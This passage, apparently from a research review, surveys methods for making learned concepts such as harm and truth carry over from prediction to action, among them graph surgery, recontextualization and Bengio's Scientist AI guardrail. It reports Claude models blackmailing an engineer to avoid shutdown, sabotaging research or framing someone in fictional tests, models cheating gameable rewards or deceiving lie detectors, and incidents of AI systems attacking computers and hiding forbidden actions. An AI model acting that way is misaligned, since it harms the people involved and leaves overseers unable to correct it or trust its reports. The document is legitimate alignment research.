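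The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so further training cannot be the cause. The model's concept of truth may have changed, or the direction may have partly measured something else, such as what the character the model was playing would assert. Lampinen and colleagues consider role-playing a plausible explanation. Either possibility is a problem for a guardrail that reads activations, because a probe fitted to short prompts may give the wrong result late in a conversation. The researchers also found that pushing activations along the same direction could have very different effects at different points. An edit's failure at one point in a long text may therefore be weak evidence about its effect elsewhere in that text.

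### Changes under further training

Comparing a model before and after training is the most direct way to see whether training changed a concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to be useful assistants. The direction representing truthfulness in the models' internal activations was very similar in both, and edits based on one model's direction worked in the other. The direction for refusing requests differed, and edits based on the base model's direction had limited effect in the assistant. Further training thus seems able to preserve one concept while changing another. But a stable direction for truthfulness doesn't show that the assistant uses it when choosing an action.

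Reinforcement learning seems to keep most of what a model has already learned. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracked the internal features (recurring activation patterns that researchers can isolate) of a small Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, quickly produced a fairly fixed set of distinctive features. Reinforcement learning added few new features but kept changing which mattered most. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) checked how often the base model would have picked the same next token as the trained model at each point in the trained model's reasoning. The base and trained models agreed more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

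A model's outputs can stay similar while the way it produces them changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that most analyses of reinforcement learning grade only outputs, and proposes tracking one fixed set of features throughout training. Tracking features would still not show how much each one affects the model's choices. If reinforcement learning changes which features matter most, a model could continue to encode that an action is harmful but give this less weight when choosing. A probe would still find the concept, so to detect the change, researchers would have to edit the same concept at several stages of training and measure how much the model's choices changed each time. None of these studies did this.

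## Training a concept to hold in both uses

Developers can repair a model's failure to act on a concept most precisely when the model is small and they can list its inputs. These repairs start from the fact that a concept learned from records may include the habits of the people who made the records. In the pneumonia data, for example, "asthma" partly meant "sent to intensive care".

### Relationships that survive a change of policy

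In the lung cancer example, Subbaswamy and colleagues use a method called graph surgery, which keeps only the relationships that stay the same when doctors change how they prescribe. Write T for lung cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin. Graph surgery predicts

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A).

The formula has no factor for the prescribing policy. A new policy changes neither the overall rate of cancer nor the way cancer and aspirin affect pain, so the prediction stays the same.

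Suppose half of all patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it report chest pain. The table gives the chance of cancer for a patient who has pain despite taking aspirin. The ordinary model learned from the first hospital's records, which don't include smoking status.

| Who gets aspirin | True chance | Ordinary model | Graph surgery |
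|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of smokers, 10% of non-smokers | 61% | 61% | 47% |
| Half of each group | 47% | 61% | 47% |
| 10% of smokers, 90% of non-smokers | 23% | 61% | 47% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from the assumptions above.*

Graph surgery is exactly right only where aspirin gives no information about smoking. At the first hospital, aspirin does give this information, and graph surgery discards it. Dropping aspirin from the model would not solve the problem, because the link between pain and cancer also depends on who takes aspirin. If a developer can only keep or drop features, the only stable prediction is the overall rate of 10% for everybody.

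The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developer draws a causal diagram, including any hidden variables, and marks the variables whose mechanisms may change. For a model that will choose actions, these include the action.
2. A program treats the marked variables as if somebody had set them from outside.
3. For every subset of the other features, the program checks whether the records are enough to calculate the resulting prediction.
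4. It fits the predictions that pass this check and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor this search returns is stable, and that if the search finds none, no stable predictor of this kind exists. Both results assume that the diagram is correct. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so the search is practical only when there are few features.

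The benefit was uneven on real data. The researchers predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on some seasons and testing on another. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests. Its squared error was lower than ordinary regression's in one season (29.9 against 32.2) but higher in another (54.8 against 47.7). The researchers had to guess the causal diagram, and a wrong guess may explain the poor results in some seasons.

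In their work on shift-stable distributions, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same rentals to measure how much accuracy a model loses by being stable. In new seasons, a model with all the weather features had an average squared error of 51. A model restricted to humidity and wind speed, which had a more stable relationship with rentals, averaged 58. But the first model's errors covered a range of 105, compared with only 35 for the second. For a bicycle company, the lower average may be worth an occasional bad season. The worst case matters more for a policy that searches over actions, because it tends to find the cases where its model is most wrong.

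A developer who can estimate how likely various changes are can also compromise by adding unstable features back one at a time until this no longer lowers the expected error. In a simulation, the resulting model did well on average. But when the developer expected only small changes, its worst case was as bad as the unstable model's.

### Removing traces of the old policy

Graph surgery requires someone to name the variables. When a network builds its own representation of a task, that representation can contain traces of the old policy that nobody notices.

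Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on records from many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after a few trials. An encoder network turns a set of recorded steps, which researchers in this field call the context, into a vector z that represents the task. Each step contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. The policy takes z as an input. These researchers use "context shift" in a narrower sense, to mean that different policies collect the context in training and in use.

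*Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that must reach a goal somewhere on a semicircle. Every recorded run heads straight for the goal, so the encoder can identify the task from the direction of travel and ignore the rewards. In a new task, this leads to an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the agent sets off in an arbitrary direction, the encoder infers that the goal lies that way, and the agent keeps going.

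The remedy trains the encoder with the loss

L = L_task + λ × I(z; (s, a)).

The first term pulls together representations from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks. The second contains the mutual information I, which measures how much information the situation s and action a carry about z. Since Gao and colleagues can't calculate this directly, they train another network to predict z from s and a alone, and penalise the encoder when that network succeeds. The encoder then has to rely more on the rewards and what happened next.

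The method also changes how the agent explores. Earlier methods guessed a task at the start and acted on the guess, which biased the data they collected. Here the agent starts with random actions and uses z only once it has some results. The table compares the method with FOCAL, an earlier method that uses the same first term. In the second task, a simulated cheetah has to run at a set speed.

| Method | Robot, usual exploration | Robot, random start | Cheetah, usual exploration | Cheetah, random start |
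|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | −14.9 | −11.8 | −69.5 | −60.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | −9.2 | −6.4 | −68.5 | −48.4 |

*Average return on new tasks. Higher (closer to zero) is better.*

When FOCAL was given existing records of the new robot task instead of collecting its own, it scored −4.4, so the full method recovers most of the lost score on that task. On the cheetah task, the new encoder made almost no difference until the agent also explored at random. But random exploration lowered the score of BOReL, another earlier method, from −56.1 to −90.1 on the same task.

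*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the same traces in another way. A generator network imitates the recorded actions, and the encoder learns representations that leave those actions as unpredictable as possible. The method did better than earlier ones on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

Both approaches require knowing which part of the data reflects the old policy. In a robot's records, that part is mainly the actions. Applying either approach to human text would be much harder, because the same words reflect both the writer's habits and the facts the writer reports.

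### Training with the decision in view

An ordinary loss penalises prediction errors whether or not they affect a decision, while a decision-focused loss measures how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one. Suppose two routes take 30 and 31 minutes. One model predicts 35 and 36, and another predicts 31 and 30.5. The second is more accurate, but relying on it means taking the slower route, so the first has the lower decision-focused loss.

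The first model's advantage disappears if the decision changes. If the driver wants to know whether either route will get them to a train that leaves in 33 minutes, the first model wrongly rules out both. Training for one decision doesn't penalize errors that don't affect that decision.

Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, keep accuracy in the objective and add a penalty for encouraging bad decisions. In their example, a tool that predicts heart attacks has learned a negative coefficient for alcohol, and a doctor might conclude that a patient should drink a glass of red wine every day. Models with different coefficients may predict about equally well, and the penalty can then favour one that leads to better decisions.

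Their method, lookahead regularization, assumes that people change their features in the direction the model associates with a better outcome. For person i, let x_i be the features, y_i the current outcome (higher is better) and f the model. A second model estimates a range for the outcome after the change, with ℓ_i as its lower end. Training minimises

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ Σ_i max(0, y_i − ℓ_i).

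If a person's outcome is now 5 and the estimated range after the change is 4 to 9, the penalty is λ × 1. The change would probably help, but the developer can't be confident it will. The range is wide for unfamiliar cases, so a prediction that sends people towards them needs a larger estimated improvement.

The ranges come from a separate model because f could otherwise reduce its penalty by predicting very good outcomes where there are no data to check them against. The separate model trains on the recorded cases, with more weight on those that resemble the cases people's decisions will produce. Since these decisions depend on f, training alternates between the two models and the case weights.

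In an experiment on wine, a simulated producer used a linear model to decide how to alter some of each wine's properties. Nobody made the altered wines, so Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated their quality with a more flexible model fitted to all the data. With ordinary training, 40% of the changes improved the wine. With lookahead regularization, the share rose to 100%, and moderate values of λ also made the predictions more accurate. When the producer could alter every property, improving the decisions made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

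In a simpler experiment with one feature, ordinary training was good enough when people made small changes, and lookahead regularization helped when they made larger ones. When the changes were very large, lookahead regularization also failed, because they led to cases unlike anything in the data.

The developer has to specify in advance how far people will move and which features they can change. The penalty doesn't protect a patient who does something else. The method also assumes that the features determine the outcome the same way before and after the change, which rules out hidden common causes such as unrecorded severity. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that if the assumptions are false, the method could make matters worse by giving up accuracy for a mistaken view of the decision. These requirements limit its use for general-purpose models, whose developers can't list the decisions people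 will base on them.

### Protecting learned features in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a concept that a network learned correctly through prediction. Suppose a network has learned to calculate harm as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is harm to the user, x₂ is harm to other people, and b₁ and b₂ are both 1. A developer adds an output weight v, initially 0, and fine-tunes the network to output twice the harm. Only the user is at risk in the fine-tuning examples, so x₂ is always 0.

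If training adjusts the whole network at once in very small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2. b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The examples don't change b₂. The output is correct on all the training examples, but a unit of harm to other people adds only 1.25 to it instead of 2. The network has learned to give harm to others about 62% of the weight it gives harm to the user, although nothing in the examples supports this difference.

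Training the output weight first avoids the problem. With the rest of the network fixed, v rises to 2 and the error disappears, so later training of the whole network has nothing to correct.

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that this kind of distortion occurs in two-layer linear networks and found the same pattern in image classifiers. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was about 2 points more accurate on familiar kinds of image than training only the output layer, but about 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar kinds. Training the output layer first and then the whole network was about 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds than ordinary fine-tuning.

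The remedy applies less directly to today's chat models because they keep the output layer they used for predicting text, so they don't start fine-tuning with an untrained one. It is still relevant to guardrails that developers build by adding a new output to a language model.

Another option is to keep some of the original prediction tasks in the training mix:

L = L_action + μ × L_prediction.

In the example, prediction tasks that involve harm to other people would push b₁ and b₂ back towards equality. A developer who no longer has the original data can instead penalise drift in the network's weights or outputs. Penalising drift is simpler, but it also hinders changes required for the new task.

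Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worse at some standard language tests. The project compared two remedies. Mixing text prediction into the training could reverse the declines on two reading tests with little reduction in reward. Strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages drift, lowered the reward considerably and never fully reversed the declines.

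Du found that truthfulness survived further training better than refusal did, so some concepts may need more protection than others. But protecting features would not by itself close a gap between a model's beliefs and its actions.

### Training on advice, testing on conduct

Researchers can check whether a concept carries over by training a model in one use and testing it in the other. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this with ethical judgement in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude, Anthropic's model, as an agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one fictional scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

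Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests, although it had the concept of blackmail. In an appendix example, a model writes that its plan could be considered blackmail, then goes ahead because of its assigned goal.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model failed mainly because its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in such stories. It misbehaved even more when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

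The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. Next they had the model write its responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and avoid deception, and deleted those instructions before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so the model itself faced no temptation.

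| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Model resists and gives better reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Model advises users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data improved the model's behaviour on the test as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of temptations nearly identical to the test's. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on similar temptations did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

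The change of use was only part of the explanation, because how well the advice carried over to conduct also depended on how Kutasov and colleagues produced it. Claude wrote a dilemma based on part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), improved the dilemma, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer with that part of the constitution in view. Without the rewrite, the advice barely carried over, and the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The carefully reasoned advice that the rewrite produced carried over almost completely, and skipping the improvement of the dilemma raised the rate only to about 2%.

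Training on documents also worked, although they resembled the tests even less. The researchers generated texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a base model to predict them. After a small amount of general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

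These gains also survived further training. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, and the versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage. Developers would want this result from feature-preserving methods, but the reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour. Rewards that favoured cheating might have reduced the gains, and the researchers don't claim their methods would prevent that.

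Adding variety to the reinforcement learning also helped. When some training conversations included more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools the task didn't need, the model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though it never had to act as an agent in training. Knowing when to apply a concept may partly depend on seeing it in settings that look different.

The study measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether advising and acting now draw on the same internal concept. Training could have strengthened the influence of "harmful" on the model's choices or changed what sort of character the model plays. Some evidence suggests that the character was not fully settled. After training on the documents, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. Editing the model's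 concept of harm before and after the advice training, then comparing the effects on advice and on action, would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less encouraging overall. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before finding one that generalized well, and several of the others changed behaviour only in narrow contexts.

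Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Evidently, a model can do well on a set of fictional dilemmas and still fail in these ways. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, the reasons a model writes down will be weaker evidence of how it made a choice, and researchers will have to rely more on its activations.

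### Training in one context for use in another

The methods so far try to make what a model learns carry over from one use to another. If the reward is flawed, a developer may want some of it not to carry over. Recontextualization is a change to reinforcement learning meant to achieve this. To stop a model from learning to lie, for instance, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. The model writes replies to prompts that include an instruction to be honest.
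2. The usual reward scores the replies, mistakes included.
3. The developer replaces the instruction with one that tells the model to lie, and trains the model on its replies as if they had followed the new prompt.

If a reply is honest, the model learns to be honest even when told to lie. If the reply is a lie that earned a high reward, the model learns to lie when asked to, which should affect its ordinary behaviour less. A milder version leaves one of the two prompts neutral.

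One test of recontextualization used GPT-4.1-mini and tasks whose scoring was easy to cheat, such as a check for certain keywords. The model was trained on the best-scoring of 50 replies to each prompt. Ordinary training made it cheat more, while recontextualization made it cheat less than before training. Using the same prompt for generating replies and for training increased cheating, whether that prompt encouraged cheating, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Generating replies under a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour and then removing the encouragement for training made the model cheat heavily, even when the training labels were perfect.

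Another experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that used a lie detector. The detector caught only 70% of lies, and the reward ranked an undetected lie above the truth. Recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. However, the researchers later found that swapping the prompts also made the training algorithm ignore many replies. Training with irrelevant replacement prompts gave similar results, as did ordinary training with the same side effect. This experiment is therefore poor evidence that the meaning of the prompts mattered, although the cheating experiment still supports that claim.

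With a detector that caught 95% of lies, deception fell from 11.2% before training to 4.4% with ordinary training and 6.0% with recontextualization, so a developer with an accurate reward has little to gain from recontextualization. The method can also make a model worse at following instructions, because it trains the model on replies that don't do what the prompt asked. In the lie-detector experiment, most replies were honest at first, so training repeatedly paired an instruction to lie with an honest answer.

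*Teaching Claude Why* used a related technique, deleting the extra instructions before training. Kutasov and colleagues also put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of well-behaved responses, which reduced misbehaviour further. Their results support both sides, because ethical reasoning carried over from advice to action, and deliberately using different prompts for writing the responses and for training on them helped to teach it.

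Some alignment researchers call such methods train-deploy mismatch. One example is the use of steering vectors, which are directions that a developer adds to a model's activations in training or in use, but not both. Another is fine-tuning a model for honesty after its main training, since the model learned its skills in a less honest state. The argument for a mismatch is that ordinary training under a flawed reward must produce good behaviour almost every time, while a model trained with a mismatch only has to retain good behaviour some of the time, as long as the developer can reliably bring it out.

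The main difficulty is that a developer can't get three benefits at once. Training is usually more effective when the version of the model that writes the training replies is similar to the version being trained, and the examples are more relevant when the version that writes them is similar to the one people will use. But the benefit of a mismatch comes from a difference between the version being trained and the one people will use. Any gap between the versions also reintroduces a form of context shift.

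A mismatch may be more promising for a model that behaves well throughout training but might generalize badly afterwards. The three versions can then be nearly identical on the training tasks. Researchers could look for edits that change the model's behaviour elsewhere but not on those tasks, then choose among them, though this is so far only a proposal.

Even a deliberate mismatch depends on some concepts staying the same. Recontextualization works only if the model understands "lie" in the training prompt as the behaviour the developer wants to prevent in use. If the model's concept of lying covers outright falsehoods but not misleading omissions, training may link only the falsehoods to the instruction, and omissions that earned a high reward could carry over into ordinary use. Epistemic contextualization, part of the Scientist AI proposal, also depends on how a model understands the labels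 in its training data that separate what somebody wrote from what is true.

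## The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor whose statements are meant to keep the same meaning throughout training and use. An ordinary language model learns words such as "true" from writers who were often mistaken or trying to persuade. Scientist AI uses different written forms for "somebody claimed X" and "X is true", and people ask their questions in the second form.

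Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the work on Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In the main paper, he and his colleagues set out requirements for such a system and argue that a system meeting them would be safe, but they report no experiments. The system's central component is a predictor Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and gives the probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05.

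### Separating claims from facts

The first step, epistemic contextualization, rewrites the data before training. It puts direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems into a factual form, and turns everything else into a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain place and time. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called this step "truthification".

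A language model trained on the original text learns to continue it as the writer would. If enough writers claimed that the Earth is flat, the model would be likely to repeat the claim. A model trained on the rewritten text learns instead that many people make this claim. Similarly, it treats a story about an AI that resists being switched off as evidence about the story's author rather than as an example to continue.

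In a May 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers would classify whole sources, such as a database of proofs, instead of checking every sentence. He said that a small percentage of errors should make little difference.

### Hidden facts behind the claims

Few verified facts exist about politics or psychology. Training therefore treats "X is true" as a latent variable, one whose value is not recorded in the data. When the system has to explain why somebody claimed X, a second component, the Explainer, must include "X is true" as a possible explanation and can add others, such as "the speaker was paid to say this". The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records.

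Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose 80% of such products are safe, and companies say so about every safe product and 95% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(safe | company says so) = 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 81%.

The company's claim that its product is safe provides almost no evidence, and a thousand advertisements repeating it add nothing if the company would have run them even for an unsafe product. If an independent laboratory approves 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval alone raises the probability that the product is safe to 97%. A model that learns how each kind of source behaves can therefore use a source's claims as evidence without assuming they are true.

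The Explainer also helps when the system answers questions. It proposes several sets of relevant statements, the predictor draws a truth value for each statement, and the system averages the results:

Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k Q(y | x, z_k),

where z_k is the k-th set of statements with its truth values. If y is a mathematical conjecture, z_k might be a sketch of a proof. The Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the predictor judges what it proposes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compare this to checking the arguments of a powerful but untrusted prover.

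The design assumes that the hidden statements will come to mean what they appear to mean. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact about a chemical compound can explain measurements, reports in several languages and failed attempts to disprove it. A model that referred only to what people say would need a separate explanation for each. Training favours compact explanations, so it should favour the explanation based on the fact.

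### From the posterior to a released answer

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. Let P₀ be a prior over causal models of the world that gives shorter descriptions more weight, and let D_n be the rewritten dataset of n records. The target for each question is

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n).

Training minimises a loss J(Q) that is zero only when Q equals P_n. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly for a world of this size, so a real predictor would only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call P_n honest because its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on what those answers might cause. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

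Releasing an answer is an action, and the design treats it as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues do with a model's own actions. To find out what would happen if the system released the number q, it asks for

Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The intervention may change the probabilities of future events but not of past ones, so the system cannot take its own answer as evidence that the answer was right. Training also must not adjust Q through the effects of a released answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions during training is an open problem.

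The same predictor then serves as a guardrail. People choose a harmful event H, which they can describe in ordinary language. For a context c, the system calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns the word "noprediction" instead of the number.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55% and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that number. The system therefore returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. The scale is sensitive to small risks, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from a third to a half.

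The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A hospital has to do something with each patient, so it would need a safe default treatment and a separate analysis of that treatment's risks.

### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real or predicted. This applies to the loss, the way training updates the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, training may penalise a predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for causing one. Developers may later record what followed from an answer and add it to the dataset for a new training run as ordinary evidence.

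The restriction on choosing saved versions matters because Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among learners could bring out steering that the loss did not reward.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability in the prior. Write σQ for the predictor Q with its questions relabelled in the same way. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

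J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν is the probability that a training step turns one predictor into another.

Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right each time. The published probability of a step right becomes the real probability, limited to between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. One predictor could steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting that a step right is likely whenever the counter is below 5 and that a step left is likely whenever it is above 5. The mirror image of this predictor would steer the counter towards −5. Consequence-invariant training has to treat these two predictors alike, so it can't favour +5 over −5. But it doesn't protect against a predictor that steers the counter towards 0, because that predictor is its own mirror image.

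Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal property is a strong requirement and hard to check from a system's outputs. They argue that training that rewards consequences in the obvious way would violate it, but exactly how the informal rule relates to the formal property is still an open question.

### The safety bound

Even with no reward for steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail, rather than a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit, A_safe. The probabilities for both cases come from P_n.

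Now sort predictors into narrow bands, so that all those in a band have nearly the same loss. The main theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' weights are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share within any band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and averaging over the bands gives the result.

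If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead a trillion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so its value as a safety guarantee depends on how small the two numbers are, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical replies to each. To let this happen, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

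But neural networks' errors are often not independent. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason alone. If 1% of the networks in a band had this fault, about 1% of the band would be dangerous. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous networks may not be rare if a network can make the harmful errors without raising its loss much.

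The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it can favour them only if danger happens to correlate with something training responds to, such as a good fit to the data. Bengio and colleagues consider a strong accidental correlation unlikely. They suggest testing for one by checking whether gradients and other quantities available during training can identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses.

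Researchers could also search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none. Random networks are a poor sample for this search because hardly any have losses as low as a finished model's.

The argument also works only if P_n is safe to use. If the ideal predictor were dangerous even with its guardrail, predictors close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell could be close to 1. The limit on each answer does not ensure that P_n is safe. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Developers would therefore also need to limit the total increase in the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment.

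For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computation, Q approaches P_n, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses P_n. This result applies to a model at the end point of training, but not to one that developers stop training earlier.

The bound concerns predictors that cause harm through coordinated errors. It doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data, people who misuse a good predictor, or several predictors that interact. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to cause harm. Because R_shell describes random networks, the guarantee requires training from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee, although he thinks this cheaper approach may still work well enough.

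### Does generalization become optimisation?

Bengio and colleagues say that their approach turns generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. P_n assigns an answer to every question, including questions about situations that have never occurred, and the safety analysis uses these answers. If Q matches P_n, the analysis has no further gap between training and use, and bringing Q closer to P_n takes more computation rather than more data.

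This works only as far as P_n is right about the world. In the invented hospital table from the first section, 13% of the asthma patients sent home died. If doctors had ignored severity, sending everyone home would also lead to a death rate of 13%. If they had mostly sent mild cases home, the rate would be 22%. Suppose the evidence leaves these two causal models equally likely. Then

P_n(death | do(home)) = ½ × 13% + ½ × 22% = 17.5%.

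A perfectly trained predictor will still give 17.5% after more training. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 15% now stops home care, but one set at 20% allows it, even though the real risk is 22%. Only new information can correct the estimate. Training on more than the hospital's table helps because that information could come from text, such as a doctor's note that only mild cases go home.

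Covariate shift can also return through the questions, because the loss J is an average over training questions, which differ from those in use. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. Their argument for accuracy then assumes that Q converges to P_n on the questions people will ask. A predictor with a low average loss may still be badly wrong on one question in a million, and a search over actions could find that question.

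### From predictor to agent

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail around existing agents, and later to build an agent from it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described an agent that asks the predictor, for each possible action a in situation s, for

P(the user's goal and the safety goal are both met | s, do(a)).

Unlike goal conditioning, this question does not favour an action for having been common in the records. However, combining success and the avoidance of harm in one probability can make the agent choose a more dangerous action. Suppose action A achieves the user's goal 90% of the time and causes harm 5% of the time, while action B achieves it 80% of the time and causes harm 0.1% of the time. If success and harm are independent, the probability of success without harm is 85.5% for A and 79.9% for B, so the agent chooses A. A separate limit on harm would rule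 out A. For plans of several steps, the question must also specify that the agent itself will take the later steps, or predictor-policy incoherence returns.

Bengio wants a single network to act as both policy and guardrail, so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. He considers it hopeless to guard against a truly adversarial policy, because no guardrail is perfect. But developers who train both parts can avoid optimising the policy in areas where the guardrail is unreliable.

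The predictor would give a range for each probability as well as a best estimate. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 1%. An action with a range of 0.2% to 0.6% would pass. An action with a range of 0.1% to 4% would fail, even if its best estimate were lower than the first action's. Training would not push the policy towards an action that failed.

Joint training removes the incentive for one network to defeat another, but it also makes the policy and the guardrail prone to the same errors. If the network is confidently wrong about a drug, it may both recommend the drug and rate it safe. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness when the model that checked a policy shared the bias of the model that chose it. Bengio says the safety guarantee does not depend on the ranges being accurate, because it comes from the same argument that coordinated errors are rare.

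The proof in the main paper, which appeared after the interview, does not cover such agents. The paper warns that training the predictor on feedback about the effects of its own actions would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance removes. In the interview, Bengio said the agent might take years rather than months.

Giving up this feedback has a drawback, because on-policy data corrected several of the errors described earlier. Bengio answers that the system can learn from records of any agent's actions and their results. Once the system has been in use for a while, those records can include its own. Retraining on them would resemble the padlock experiment, in which training on a model's own games corrected its forecasts, but developers would have to wait for a new training run to get the benefit.

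### Meaning, hidden knowledge and causes

One objection is that the factual form may not work for questions about intentions, politics and harm, where it matters most, because training examples of this form come mainly from mathematics, programming and science. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could not learn without any verified facts. The main purpose of these facts is to teach the model how to express a property of the world, and the hidden statements then give it practice with this form in other fields. Where a field has too little evidence, he expects the model to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which a guardrail can treat as a reason to refuse.

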